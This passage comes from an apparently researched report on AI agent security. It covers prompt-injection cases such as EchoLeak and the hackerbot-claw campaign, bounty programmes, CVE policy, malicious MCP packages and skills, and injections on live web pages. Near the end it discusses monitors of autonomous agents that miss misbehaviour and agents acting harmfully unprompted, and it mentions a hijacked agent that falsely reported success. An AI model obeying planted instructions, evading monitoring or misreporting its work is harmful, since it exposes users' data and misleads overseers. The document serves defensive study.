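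These flaws are hard to fix, as one failed repair shows. LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data, ran database queries written by a model, and an attacker could use those queries to create files. The repair tool blocked queries that contained a dangerous keyword, including harmless ones. OpenClaw's command filter had failed for much the same reason. LlamaIndex's developers instead used the database's permission system to forbid the dangerous action.

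### What practitioners fear and what databases record

OWASP now publishes two lists. The Top 10 for LLM Applications treats the model as one component of a program. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, covers models that use tools, keep memories and act on their own. In the post announcing it, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, name a known case for six of the ten risks:

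| Agent risk | Case named at launch |
|---|---|
| Goal hijack | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | None |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | GitHub's MCP server |
| Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT |
| Memory and context poisoning | Gemini |
| Insecure communication between agents | None |
| Cascading failures | None |
| Exploitation of people's trust in agents | None |
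| Rogue agents | Replit |

The post says that these "are not theoretical risks", but the evidence then was stronger for some than for others. Later research has filled some of the gaps. AgentCorruption is a clear case of privilege abuse. In Tenet's attack on Sentry, one agent passed an attacker's advice to another, which at least comes close to insecure communication between agents.

For the 2026 edition of its LLM list, OWASP compared practitioners' votes with recorded incidents for the first time. It collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The vote still counted for three-quarters of the ranking. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, a position broadly supported by both the vote and the incidents.

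Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but that it would have missed the top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone. OWASP attributes the gap to teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

The count is low at least partly because many successful injection attacks never enter these databases. Comment and Control had no CVE when Guan published it, and OpenClaw's maintainers usually close reports that rely only on prompt injection. A low count therefore doesn't show that defences are working.

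OWASP also moved improper output handling from fifth place to last. In LiLCVE, however, 34 of the 41 model-dependent flaws came from running, displaying or interpreting a model's output unsafely. The risks on OWASP's list overlap, so someone else might classify many of those 34 as prompt injection or excessive agency.

### Is agent security a new problem?

There is a strong case that agent security is old software security. Most of the labelled coding weaknesses are familiar, and so is the broader mistake behind prompt injection. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), from Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, places prompt injection in a long history of programs misreading data as code, to which language models add "a new twist".

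By contrast, Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that some threats to agents have "no direct analogues" in traditional software security. One example is a document that corrupts an agent's memory and changes its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session. Another is a malicious MCP server that looks like a legitimate one.

Both attacks have fairly close analogues. Websites have long been vulnerable to stored cross-site scripting, in which a site saves an attacker's text and later runs it as code in another visitor's browser. LiLCVE includes a case in a chatbot interface. A malicious MCP server resembles a malicious software package. Chu's phrase "no direct analogues" is too strong, though Chu is right that an agent's memory and tools give these attacks new places to happen.

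Even if models never obeyed planted text, the forged click in Claude for Chrome would still work, and so would DNS rebinding, the attack through Gemini CLI's settings and most of the flaws in OpenClaw's advisories. These are old kinds of software flaw, and engineers already know how to fix them.

If instead the software had no bugs and every agent had only the permissions it needed, EchoLeak would have no way to send data out, and Cline's issue agent couldn't reach the publishing tokens. In Gray Swan's 2026 contest, a marketing email had to make an assistant leave a deadline out of its summary. That attack could still work at least in part, because the assistant needs to read the email and write the summary to do its job.

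Unlike SQL injection, prompt injection has no reliable fix. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that OWASP's Ariel Fogel still called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. Conventional security can greatly limit what an attacker gains from a hijacked agent, and in most of the published cases it would have prevented the worst damage. But it can't make an agent's answers trustworthy after the agent has read text from an untrusted source.

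### How the source of the evidence changes the answer

Prompt injection can look like a minor problem or the main one, depending on the records that researchers use:

| Evidence | How prominent prompt injection is |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw's advisories | 11 of 470 concern the text that the model receives |
| LiLCVE's starting set | 41 of 2,888 flaws need a model, whether or not through prompt injection |
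| GitHub advisories relabelled by Shifat and colleagues | 18 of 100 |
| OWASP's incident data | Outside the top ten |
| OWASP's vote of practitioners | First |
| The 16 prominent cases | 12 involve untrusted text treated as instruction |
| Gray Swan's 2026 contest | All successful attacks, because of the rules |

CVEs and advisories mostly record defects in code, so a study based on them will tend to find old kinds of bugs. Shifat and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only published GitHub advisories and so missed flaws disclosed elsewhere.

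Chu's survey has the opposite limitation. It covers 116 research papers and, as Chu acknowledges, systematically leaves out vendor advisories and talks from Black Hat and DEF CON. Researchers have less reason to write a paper about another unchecked file path than about a new way to corrupt an agent's memory, which may be why the threats in the survey look unfamiliar.

Conference talks favour complete attack chains because audiences want to see what an attacker can achieve. They are therefore the best source on how flaws combine, but a chain that fails at the last step rarely gets a talk, even if its earlier steps would work against other products. Competitions measure how a model behaves when the organisers have fixed everything around it, and they are usually short. Chu found that none of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that carry over between sessions. This lack of testing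 may partly explain why few of the published cases involve poisoned memories.

A company that chose its defences by counting CVEs would check its inputs carefully but might ignore prompt injection. A company that relied on competition results might buy the most resistant model but leave its credentials exposed. A contest could have shown that the model in Cline's issue agent would follow instructions in a stranger's issue title, but not that doing so could expose the publishing tokens.

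## How vulnerability disclosure is adapting to agents

Coordinated disclosure works well for a flaw that appears every time in a known version of a product and disappears once the vendor fixes it, such as the unchecked arguments in Anthropic's Git server. A model's tendency to follow planted instructions is different, because no update has removed it. Since 2025, several large vendors have rewritten their bounty rules to account for agents. Meanwhile, AI-written reports have overwhelmed some bounty programmes, and their owners have become warier of reports from strangers.

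### Where the usual process breaks down

A model can respond differently each time it reads the same text, so a vendor may fail to reproduce a real flaw. If an injection works 10% of the time and the vendor tries it ten times, there is about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that every try fails. An attacker who sent the same text to 1,000 agents could still expect about 100 successes. Small samples can mislead researchers too, since five successes in ten runs are consistent with a true rate from about 19% to 81%.

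Models also make up evidence. A model asked to run a program may claim to have run it and produce plausible output. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* lists such fabricated output among the issues that typically earn no bounty. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI vulnerabilities often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix.

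Someone who reports a bug in installed software can name the version, but the vendor of a hosted assistant can change its model, instructions or filters overnight, and an outsider may see only that yesterday's attack no longer works. Vendors have started to ask for other evidence. Microsoft wants the ID of the conversation where the attack took place. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that Google wants people to report harmful content through the product itself because this captures the model version and the user's context.

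It is also hard to tell when a vendor has fixed an agent flaw. After Salesforce closed one route out of Agentforce, Zenity found another. Some vendors now decline to pay for individual bypasses while they work on a broader fix. In the May 2026 version of its bounty rules, Anthropic says it is working on a more complete fix for attacks that get around Claude Code's permission prompts. Until that fix is ready, it will probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. Microsoft typically pays nothing for a type of vulnerability if it is already investigating broad mitigations for it. It makes little sense to pay repeatedly for reports of the same underlying problem, but neither company's rules give a date for the broader fix, and users remain exposed until it arrives.

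Several companies usually contribute to one agent, and each can say that another is responsible for a flaw. In its Copilot rules, Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. OpenAI's programme lists its browser and ChatGPT Agent but doesn't mention other companies' products that use its models. Microsoft's rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot exclude agents that users have built insecurely. Anthropic holds users responsible if they let Claude Code edit files without asking and other software then runs one of those files.

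Each exclusion is reasonable on its own, since a vendor can't fix every customer's careless setup. But suppose a company builds an agent with Microsoft's tools and an OpenAI model, and an outsider discovers that it leaks customer records. Microsoft might blame the company's design or OpenAI's model, OpenAI might blame someone else's product, and the company might have nobody assigned to read such reports.

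### What four companies pay for

Microsoft's Copilot bounty programme dates from 2023. Google launched a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025, and OpenAI (2026) followed in March with a Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts AI-specific risks even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Anthropic covers its agents in its general security bounty.

| Company | Does prompt injection count? | What a report must show | Payment |
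|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes, if it causes a harmful action or leaks data | A clear threat within scope, which the researcher has verified | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes, if it affects the security of someone other than the attacker | At least moderate severity, reproducible on the latest version | $250 to $30,000, depending on the type of flaw |
| OpenAI (Safety Bug Bounty) | Yes, if an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent | A harmful action or a leak of sensitive information, reproducible at least 50% of the time | Up to $7,500 |
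| Anthropic | The rules don't name it | A flaw in Anthropic's code or infrastructure, with reproducible steps and a working proof of concept | $100 in two special cases, with no other sums in the rules |

Press reports appeared to conflict over whether Google's AI bug bounty covered prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported that prompt injections were out of scope. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* cites two from Google's list of qualifying bugs. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The reports could both be right if Google excludes injections that only change what a model writes. Kotsovinos and Flynn support this reading, since they redirect only "content-based safety concerns" to the feedback button.

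Microsoft draws a similar line in its severity scale for AI systems. In the late 2024 version, Microsoft rated a prompt injection "critical" if it could steal another user's data or act on that user's behalf without a click, and "important", one level lower, if the victim had to click on something. If the attacker could influence only the model's output, Microsoft treated it as a content issue and assessed it separately.

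EchoLeak would be critical on this scale, but the payment also depends on how the flaw is categorised. Microsoft's scale puts prompt injection under "inference manipulation", for which the Copilot programme pays at most $8,000, compared with $12,000 for information disclosure and $30,000 for code injection. When a report fits several categories, Microsoft pays the highest single award. Researchers therefore have good reason to keep working on an injection until it runs code, and to describe it by that result. This may help explain why so few database entries are labelled as prompt injection.

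Microsoft 365 Copilot, where EchoLeak was found, had a much narrower bounty programme. In 2026 it ran for only 30 days, from February 17 to March 18, and was open only to participants in a live hacking event. Reports that fall outside it may still earn a reward under Microsoft's standard policy.

OpenAI's rule on reproducibility is the most exact, and probably too strict. The office-style email that worked against ChatGPT in half of test runs would barely qualify, and an injection that worked one time in ten would be excluded no matter how many people an attacker sent it to. OpenAI needs some threshold to keep its staff from spending too much time rerunning attacks that worked once. It could instead ask for the number of attempts and successes, then weigh the success rate against the harm and the number of people an attacker could reach.

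The top payment of $7,500 is also hard to earn. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a report must describe a consistently reproducible, high-severity issue and recommend clear mitigations to qualify. An outsider can suggest removing a tool or adding a confirmation step, but can hardly recommend how to retrain the model. The programme does explicitly cover flaws in connectors and MCP integrations that could cause material harm.

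Anthropic's rules are the least clear about prompt injection. They limit the bounty to infrastructure and code, and exclude "model content and responses", including jailbreaks. When a hijacked agent steals a file, the theft involves both the model's response and the code that let the agent act. Anthropic has accepted that its reporting programme covers this kind of data theft, so researchers have a precedent, but it would be better to write this into the rules.

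Under its 2026 rules, Anthropic may also pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. Guan received the same amount in November 2025 for the flaw in Claude Code Security Review that Anthropic had rated critical. Anthropic now considers flaws in GitHub Actions less important unless the researcher can show an effect on a core product, so a similar report might not earn much more today.

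None of the four programmes normally pays for an attack that only distorts an agent's answer. In the Gray Swan scenario with the contract deadline, marking the message as read would probably count as an action under Microsoft's scale. Leaving the deadline out of the summary would be a content issue, although the omission is what could make the user lose the contract.

### Whether agent flaws should have CVEs

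The main argument for assigning a CVE is that people running an old version otherwise get no warning, a complaint The Next Web made about Guan's three attacks. Public records are also useful in the longer term, because anyone studying which mistakes recur has to rely on them.

There are three main objections. Customers of a hosted service often have nothing to install. A model's tendency to obey hostile text has no clear version in which it began or was fixed. A public notice could also help attackers, particularly if the fix is partial.

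All three objections are weak for an installed tool such as Gemini CLI. Its automatic trust in a folder's settings was a stable defect, a specific change fixed it, and users had to install that change. Silence would also have done little to hinder attackers, because Gemini CLI's code is public and they could compare the versions before and after the fix. Google assigned a CVE. AWS assigned none when Amazon Q ran commands without approval, although it had fixed an ordinary rule about which commands need approval and developers had to update to get the fix.

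Microsoft 365 Copilot is a harder case because Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, so a scanner had nothing to find on customers' computers. The CVE was still useful because companies learned from it that outsiders could have stolen their data before May 2025. They could then check whatever logs they had or reconsider which files Copilot should be able to search. By the time the details were published, attackers could do little with them against Copilot, but they could try the same idea on other assistants.

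Customers of a hosted service may also need to act when the provider changes it. AWS's February 2026 change to AgentCore covered newly deployed agents, so customers needed to check their older ones. An advisory would have reached more of these customers than AWS's documentation or Zenity's research.

The argument about unstable defects is much stronger for weaknesses in a model. A CVE for the way Gemini models follow instructions in invisible characters, for example, would have no patched version to recommend. Scanners might flag every product that uses Gemini, even those that remove invisible characters first, and people would soon learn to ignore the warning. It would be more useful for Google to maintain a page listing the attack's measured success rate against each model.

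The CVE Program's existing rules already cover most agent vulnerabilities. Whether a flaw should get a CVE depends on the potential harm and on whether customers must act. Under those rules, Amazon Q's flaw should have had a CVE if AWS had accepted that it was a vulnerability. The process is weak because the vendor often makes the first decision about whether a flaw in its own product is a vulnerability.

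### Flaw reports, legal protection and new duties

Weaknesses in models need some other kind of record. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard reports for AI flaws, which would cover more than conventional vulnerabilities. They also called for broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a way to pass each report to every company that shares the flaw. Sharing reports suits agents particularly well, because the attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's contest also worked on every other model the researchers tried, but each vendor's bounty is set up for reports about its own products.

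Legal protection is a problem because testing an agent often involves several companies' systems. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that it judges to be in good faith. In return, researchers must not compromise other people's accounts, keep any data they collect, or go further than they need to prove the flaw. But this promise doesn't bind other companies, and someone who plants text in a GitHub issue to test Claude is also using GitHub's service. OpenAI explicitly requires that any MCP testing comply with the terms of the third parties involved.

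It is less clear how far Anthropic's promise protects people who study a model's behaviour. The promise covers research that follows the bounty policy, which puts jailbreaks out of scope and gives a separate email address for them. HackerOne, the platform that hosts the programme, introduced a safe harbour for AI research in 2026 to deal with this sort of uncertainty. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of AI systems as authorised, but it gives researchers no protection from companies that have not adopted it.

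The Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, also requires vendors there to report some flaws, starting September 11, 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform the affected users.

The Act covers products with digital elements and the remote services they need to work. It therefore probably applies to a coding agent sold for developers' computers, but not to a chatbot used only through a website. The duty to report a vulnerability depends on active exploitation, so a conference demonstration isn't enough. EchoLeak would probably not have qualified, since nobody reported evidence of malicious use. A requirement due to take effect in December 2027 could matter more for flaws that researchers find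 before attackers do. Manufacturers will have to publish information about vulnerabilities once they have released a fix, which would make it harder to repair an installed agent quietly.

### Too many reports

Bounty programmes rest on the assumption that a convincing report takes effort to write. With AI it takes much less effort, whether or not the flaw is real, and the recipient still has to check each report.

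The open-source project curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports on January 31, 2026. The bounty had worked well for years. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards since April 2019 in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). That is a little over $1,100 per flaw, which is cheap for such widely used software. But TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's conclusion that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith. Curl still welcomes valid reports, but removing that incentive means it no longer pays people who find real flaws.

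Google, which has a far larger security budget, ran into the same problem. On October 1, 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as Go and Angular. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes Google as saying that the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid. Google still accepts some of these reports through other programmes and has promised an update in early 2027.

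GitHub split its bug bounty program into public and private schemes, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). GitHub (2026) says the permanent, invitation-only tier offers higher payments and faster responses to researchers with a record of good work. In an earlier post, GitHub had asked everyone to include a working proof of concept and said that one validated finding was worth more than ten speculative ones. Anthropic's rules similarly let the company dismiss false or theoretical reports "written by AI" and require researchers to validate every vulnerability themselves.

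Demanding proof is the fairest of these responses, because reviewers judge the report rather than the person who sent it. But an agent flaw that appears in one run out of ten is harder to prove than an unchecked file path, and a busy reviewer may think an honest report of it is made up. Invitation-only tiers put people with no record in security at a disadvantage. Some of them may have useful findings, because anyone who can write an email can test an email assistant. They can still use GitHub's public scheme, but they will wait longer and earn less than invited researchers.

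But some AI-written reports are useful. Kotsovinos and Flynn say that Google's AI tools have found previously unknown flaws in well-tested, widely used software, and that humans alone will find it increasingly hard to keep up. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, Google has cut its payments for Chrome, and its Android programme now prioritises types of flaw that are harder for AI tools to detect. This suggests that AI tools are finding real flaws. GitHub's *How bug bounty sharpens one researcher’s security skills* links to a post reporting that the company's public advisory database is handling more vulnerability reports than ever.

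Open-source maintainers have to read the valid reports too, and then fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes steps to limit this burden when the company's own AI finds flaws in other people's software. A human researcher generally confirms each finding, and Anthropic discloses in its report that AI discovered the flaw and includes a suggested patch where possible. Anthropic also says it will try to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports.

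The same policy will give maintainers much less time than the current 90 days. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to share details after 30 days if the severity is critical or high and after 45 days otherwise, or as soon as a patch is out. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. The target for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting is seven days. After a patch, Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to update.

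Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers can use similar tools to find the same flaws, and vendors can often meet them. Of the five products in Rehberger's table that had fixes by the time he published, four were fixed within about three weeks, and GitHub Copilot took 44 days. All five had companies behind them, however, and Anthropic's policy also covers projects that volunteers run in their spare time. If a project doesn't respond, a deadline mainly determines how soon users find out about the flaw. Anthropic plans to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days without a response. That might have helped Khan, who tried for 39 days to get a proper response from Cline before publishing.

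Anthropic does not offer the same terms to people who find flaws in its own products. In its bounty rules, it supports their right to publish and refers them to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. But it also asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it has given written permission, and it sets no deadline for giving it.

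## Whether real attackers use what researchers demonstrate

Disclosure deadlines exist because attackers might find a flaw, or read about it, before users have a fix. For AI agents, there is far more evidence of what researchers can do than of what attackers have done. A report of an attack on an agent may offer any of four levels of evidence:

| Evidence | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
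| A flaw | An attack may be possible | Unchecked arguments in Anthropic's Git server |
| A working demonstration | An attack succeeded at least once, in conditions the researcher chose | EchoLeak |
| A hostile attempt | Somebody tried an attack on a real target without permission | Prompt injections sent to Datadog in 2026 |
| Confirmed harm | A real victim lost something | The tampered Cline release |

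People often present weaker evidence as stronger. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers exploit, reviews code that others publish as proofs of concept. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's most common reason for rejecting a GitHub repository is that it contains no exploit code.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

In late February 2026, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw began attacking the build pipelines of well-known open-source projects. Its owner described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations.

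Datadog was one of the targets. *When an AI agent came knocking*, a first-hand report by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, counts 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments from the attacker's account across nine repositories in four days.

The attack that worked on Datadog exploited a workflow that copied the names of changed files into a script, which let a stranger run commands by choosing a file name. It did not involve fooling a model. Datadog's AI reviewer flagged the malicious pull request about half a minute after it appeared. The attacker's first attempt failed, but a second 18 minutes later ran code in the pipeline and pushed a harmless commit to a new branch. The attack got no further because Datadog's rules prevented workflows from changing the main branch or approving pull requests, and the attacker could not reach any critical secrets. Datadog merged a fix that afternoon.

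About two hours after the first attack, the account opened two issues in Datadog's main repository, where an agent running on Claude assigns incoming issues to teams. Together, they contained instructions to label every open issue, edit the file that lists the code's owners and write a story about hackerbot-claw. Claude identified both as prompt injections and carried on with its task. According to Hamsen and colleagues, the attacker could not have reached sensitive secrets even if Claude had followed the instructions.

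*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes the same thing at another project, where two pull requests replaced the project's standing instructions for Claude with the attacker's own. This is close to the weakness Meged found in OpenAI's Codex workflow. Claude refused both times, and the project had limited Claude's tools so that it could not have made the changes the attacker wanted.

Older methods did much more damage. Some workflows ran a stranger's code with the project's own permissions, a mistake that security teams have known about for years. The attacker exploited this mistake to steal a token from awesome-go, one of the most popular repositories on GitHub, after six tries over 18 hours. The attacker also stole a token from Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner made by Aqua Security. According to Sharma's summary of Aqua's disclosure, the stolen token was used to make the repository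 private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious file to a marketplace for editor extensions.

The confirmed harm in this campaign therefore came from ordinary pipeline mistakes. All four known prompt injections failed, which is encouraging, but four attempts are very few. If each had an even chance of success, all four would still fail about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker allowed 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of success against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against the older Sonnet 4.5.

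It is unclear how much of the campaign an agent ran by itself. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory for open-source maintainers, calls the campaign autonomous. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* reports that the attacker used OpenClaw, and links the campaign to a throwaway account. Some of that account's activity looks like reused training material and some looks like deliberate preparation, so a person probably did at least part of the planning.

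### Malicious tools for agents

An attacker can also bypass the model by getting people to install a malicious tool. In 2025, somebody published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, imitating the email service Postmark. The first fifteen versions worked as advertised, but the next added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the attacker. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to September 17.

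The evidence that this package was malicious is strong. Postmark confirmed that it was an impostor that stole users' emails, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a record in a public database of malicious packages, describes the same behaviour.

The number of victims is much less certain. Koi, the security company that found the package, estimated that 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through it. Koi got the figure of 300 by assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and called it a guess. But ThaiCERT puts total downloads at about 1,643 before the package left npm. If that is right, 1,500 downloads can't have been a typical week, and probably far fewer than 300 organisations were affected.

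An agent using postmark-mcp would have detected nothing wrong, since the tool did send the email it was called to send. Removing the package from npm didn't remove it from computers that already had it.

Attackers have used OpenClaw skills in a similarly old-fashioned way. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 (86%) included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, as the false Yahoo Finance skill did. Most were conventional malware, though a few did something specific to agents, such as rewriting the agent's identity and goals.

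The number of malicious skills is a poor guide to the number of attackers. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious by their behaviour, and a single actor accounted for 54% of the activity. Koi's audit of ClawHub found about 12% to be malicious, but the two studies covered different collections and used different tests, so neither percentage describes agent skills in general.

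### Prompt injections on live web pages

Attacks on web-browsing agents leave more public evidence, because anyone can search web pages for planted instructions. The largest count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion pages from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, and checked the matches by hand. About half were false alarms, such as articles explaining prompt injection. That left 15,387 injections, which they sorted by apparent aim:

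| Apparent aim | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 57.8% |
| Stop AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 26.6% |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20.1% |
| Override the model's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17.1% |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 9.9% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

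The shares add up to more than 100% because some injections had several aims. Of the 13 theft attempts, nine targeted only the model's hidden instructions and four targeted secrets. The disruptive group includes 157 injections with harmful commands, such as one to delete a database.

Injections were also rare, appearing on about eight of every million pages in the web archive. Most came from the sites' own operators, many of whom seem to have been annoyed by AI companies copying their pages.

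The injections also rarely worked. When the researchers gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the injections and asked for a summary, the models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The test didn't include agents with tools, so it didn't measure how often an agent would have sent money or deleted files.

Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after scanning the same archive. It found mostly pranks, attempts to influence AI summaries or search results, and attempts to keep AI away. It also found a few injections aimed at theft or destruction, many of them apparently experiments by individual site owners. Google gave no count for each category, but reported that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

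Two security companies described the threat in much stronger terms. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten cases found by Forcepoint. By Sewani's labels, two were meant to get money, one to obtain an API key, one to delete files and one to steer an agent to a site's administration page. The other five were meant to promote something, spoil an answer or block it.

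Even some of the serious cases may be less serious than they look. The page asking for an API key may have been a puzzle, because it also told the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest. Sewani describes a page asking agents to send $5,000 through PayPal as a weaponised attack, but doesn't show that anyone lost money.

That PayPal page is also among the twelve cases that Unit 42 published in March, so adding the companies' totals would count it twice. Unit 42 classed 28.6% of its detections as attempts to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% as data destruction and 6.2% as unauthorised transactions. These labels describe the instructions in the text, however unlikely they were to work, so a joke on a personal website telling an AI to delete its database would count as critical.

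One of Unit 42's cases does look like the work of a criminal. A page selling "military glasses" with a false discount and fake customer comments contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad checker.

Google's reading of the evidence is more convincing for the open web, although Google sells AI agents and has an interest in playing down the threat. But all of these searches look mostly for familiar phrases. OpenAI says the most effective injections now resemble confidence tricks, and a well-written one might contain none of those phrases. The searches would also miss anything sent by email, posted behind a login or shown only to AI visitors, so they would not find an attack like EchoLeak.

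### How often attackers exploit published flaws

Across all software, attackers exploit few published flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites VulnCheck's estimate that attackers exploit about 1.4%, a share that stayed stable as the year's count of new CVEs passed 100,000. For 2025, CyberScoop reports that attackers exploited 422 of more than 40,000 new flaws, or about 1%.

The 1.4% rate is a poor guide to agents. It would imply about eight exploited flaws among OpenClaw's 602 advisories, but there is no good reason to expect OpenClaw to be average. The rate covers a huge range of software, including obscure products that few attackers would bother with. It also covers only recorded flaws, and an attacker who hijacks an agent with a prompt injection may not need one.

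Even for ordinary software, the share of published flaws that attackers exploit is less meaningful than it appears. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not calculate it, on the grounds that the number of CVEs has grown partly because more organisations can now issue them, which has no effect on how many flaws attackers use.

Another VulnCheck figure, reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), covers flaws that AI tools discovered, not flaws in AI agents.

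### Why the evidence could mislead in either direction

Published research probably makes agents look more dangerous than they are for a typical user. Researchers prefer famous products and rarely give talks about failed attacks. Many work for companies that sell protection. Sharma's account of hackerbot-claw repeatedly advertises StepSecurity's product, and Koi and Forcepoint end their reports with sales pitches. These commercial interests are a reason to distrust their estimates and adjectives more than their basic facts, several of which the affected companies have confirmed.

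Other biases hide real attacks. Users of postmark-mcp had no obvious sign that someone was copying their email, and an agent that Tenet hijacked through Cloudflare's logs reported that it had solved the problem. A company that notices an attack may prefer not to publicise it. If the flaw has no CVE, as with Comment and Control, it can't appear in a list of exploited CVEs.

Official lists can miss widespread attacks even when the flaws have CVEs. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy copies of a medical records system that VulnCheck put online in November. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks using eight flaws, none of which were in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Without decoys or similar monitoring for agents, a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that few are happening.

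Publishing a flaw can also help attackers. The attacks on OpenEMR began within 24 hours of VulnCheck assigning CVEs to five of the flaws. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports broader figures from the security company Rapid7. But attackers don't always wait for publication. VulnCheck found that they had begun exploiting almost 30% of the flaws on its 2025 list by the day the CVE appeared (Infosecurity Magazine, *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*). Some of those flaws had appeared in public advisories before they had a CVE, so the figure overstates how many the attackers found for themselves.

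There is little sign so far that published research on prompt injection has helped many attackers. Google looked for the data theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025 and did not find significant use of them on the web, probably because criminals have had easier options. A fake prerequisite or a carelessly written workflow gives an attacker the same credentials without depending on how a model responds. Google expects attackers to use prompt injection more as agents become more capable and attackers use AI to cut their costs.

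## What the findings predict about more autonomous agents

Most of the agents that researchers have hijacked were doing short tasks, such as answering a question or sorting an issue. Companies increasingly want agents that can work for hours or days by themselves. Conference findings seem to offer a way to predict how these agents will fail:

1. Most published flaws lie in permissions, credentials and the software around the model.
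2. More autonomous agents will work amid the same weaknesses, for longer and with less review.
3. They will therefore fail in similar ways.

The first premise is broadly true of the published cases, partly because vulnerability databases and bounty programmes mostly cover defects that an attacker could exploit. If models sometimes caused harm without an attacker, these records would contain few examples.

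The second premise is right about time. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. The premise is less clearly right about review, because companies are adding automated monitoring as they remove human checks. But OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers that the company's monitoring can miss problems, and recommends human approval for consequential actions. That check is also weak, because people approve almost everything. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much its Astra model's reasoning can reveal about misbehaviour. An autonomous agent may therefore get a lot of review that doesn't work very well.

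Even if both premises hold, something has to trigger the failure. In nearly all the published research, an outsider triggers it by hijacking the agent or the software around it. A failure can also be self-directed, meaning the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for, usually while trying to finish its assigned task. An exposed credential is dangerous in both cases, but conference talks mostly test hijacking. The best test of whether their findings also apply to self-directed failures came in July 2026.

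### The Hugging Face incident

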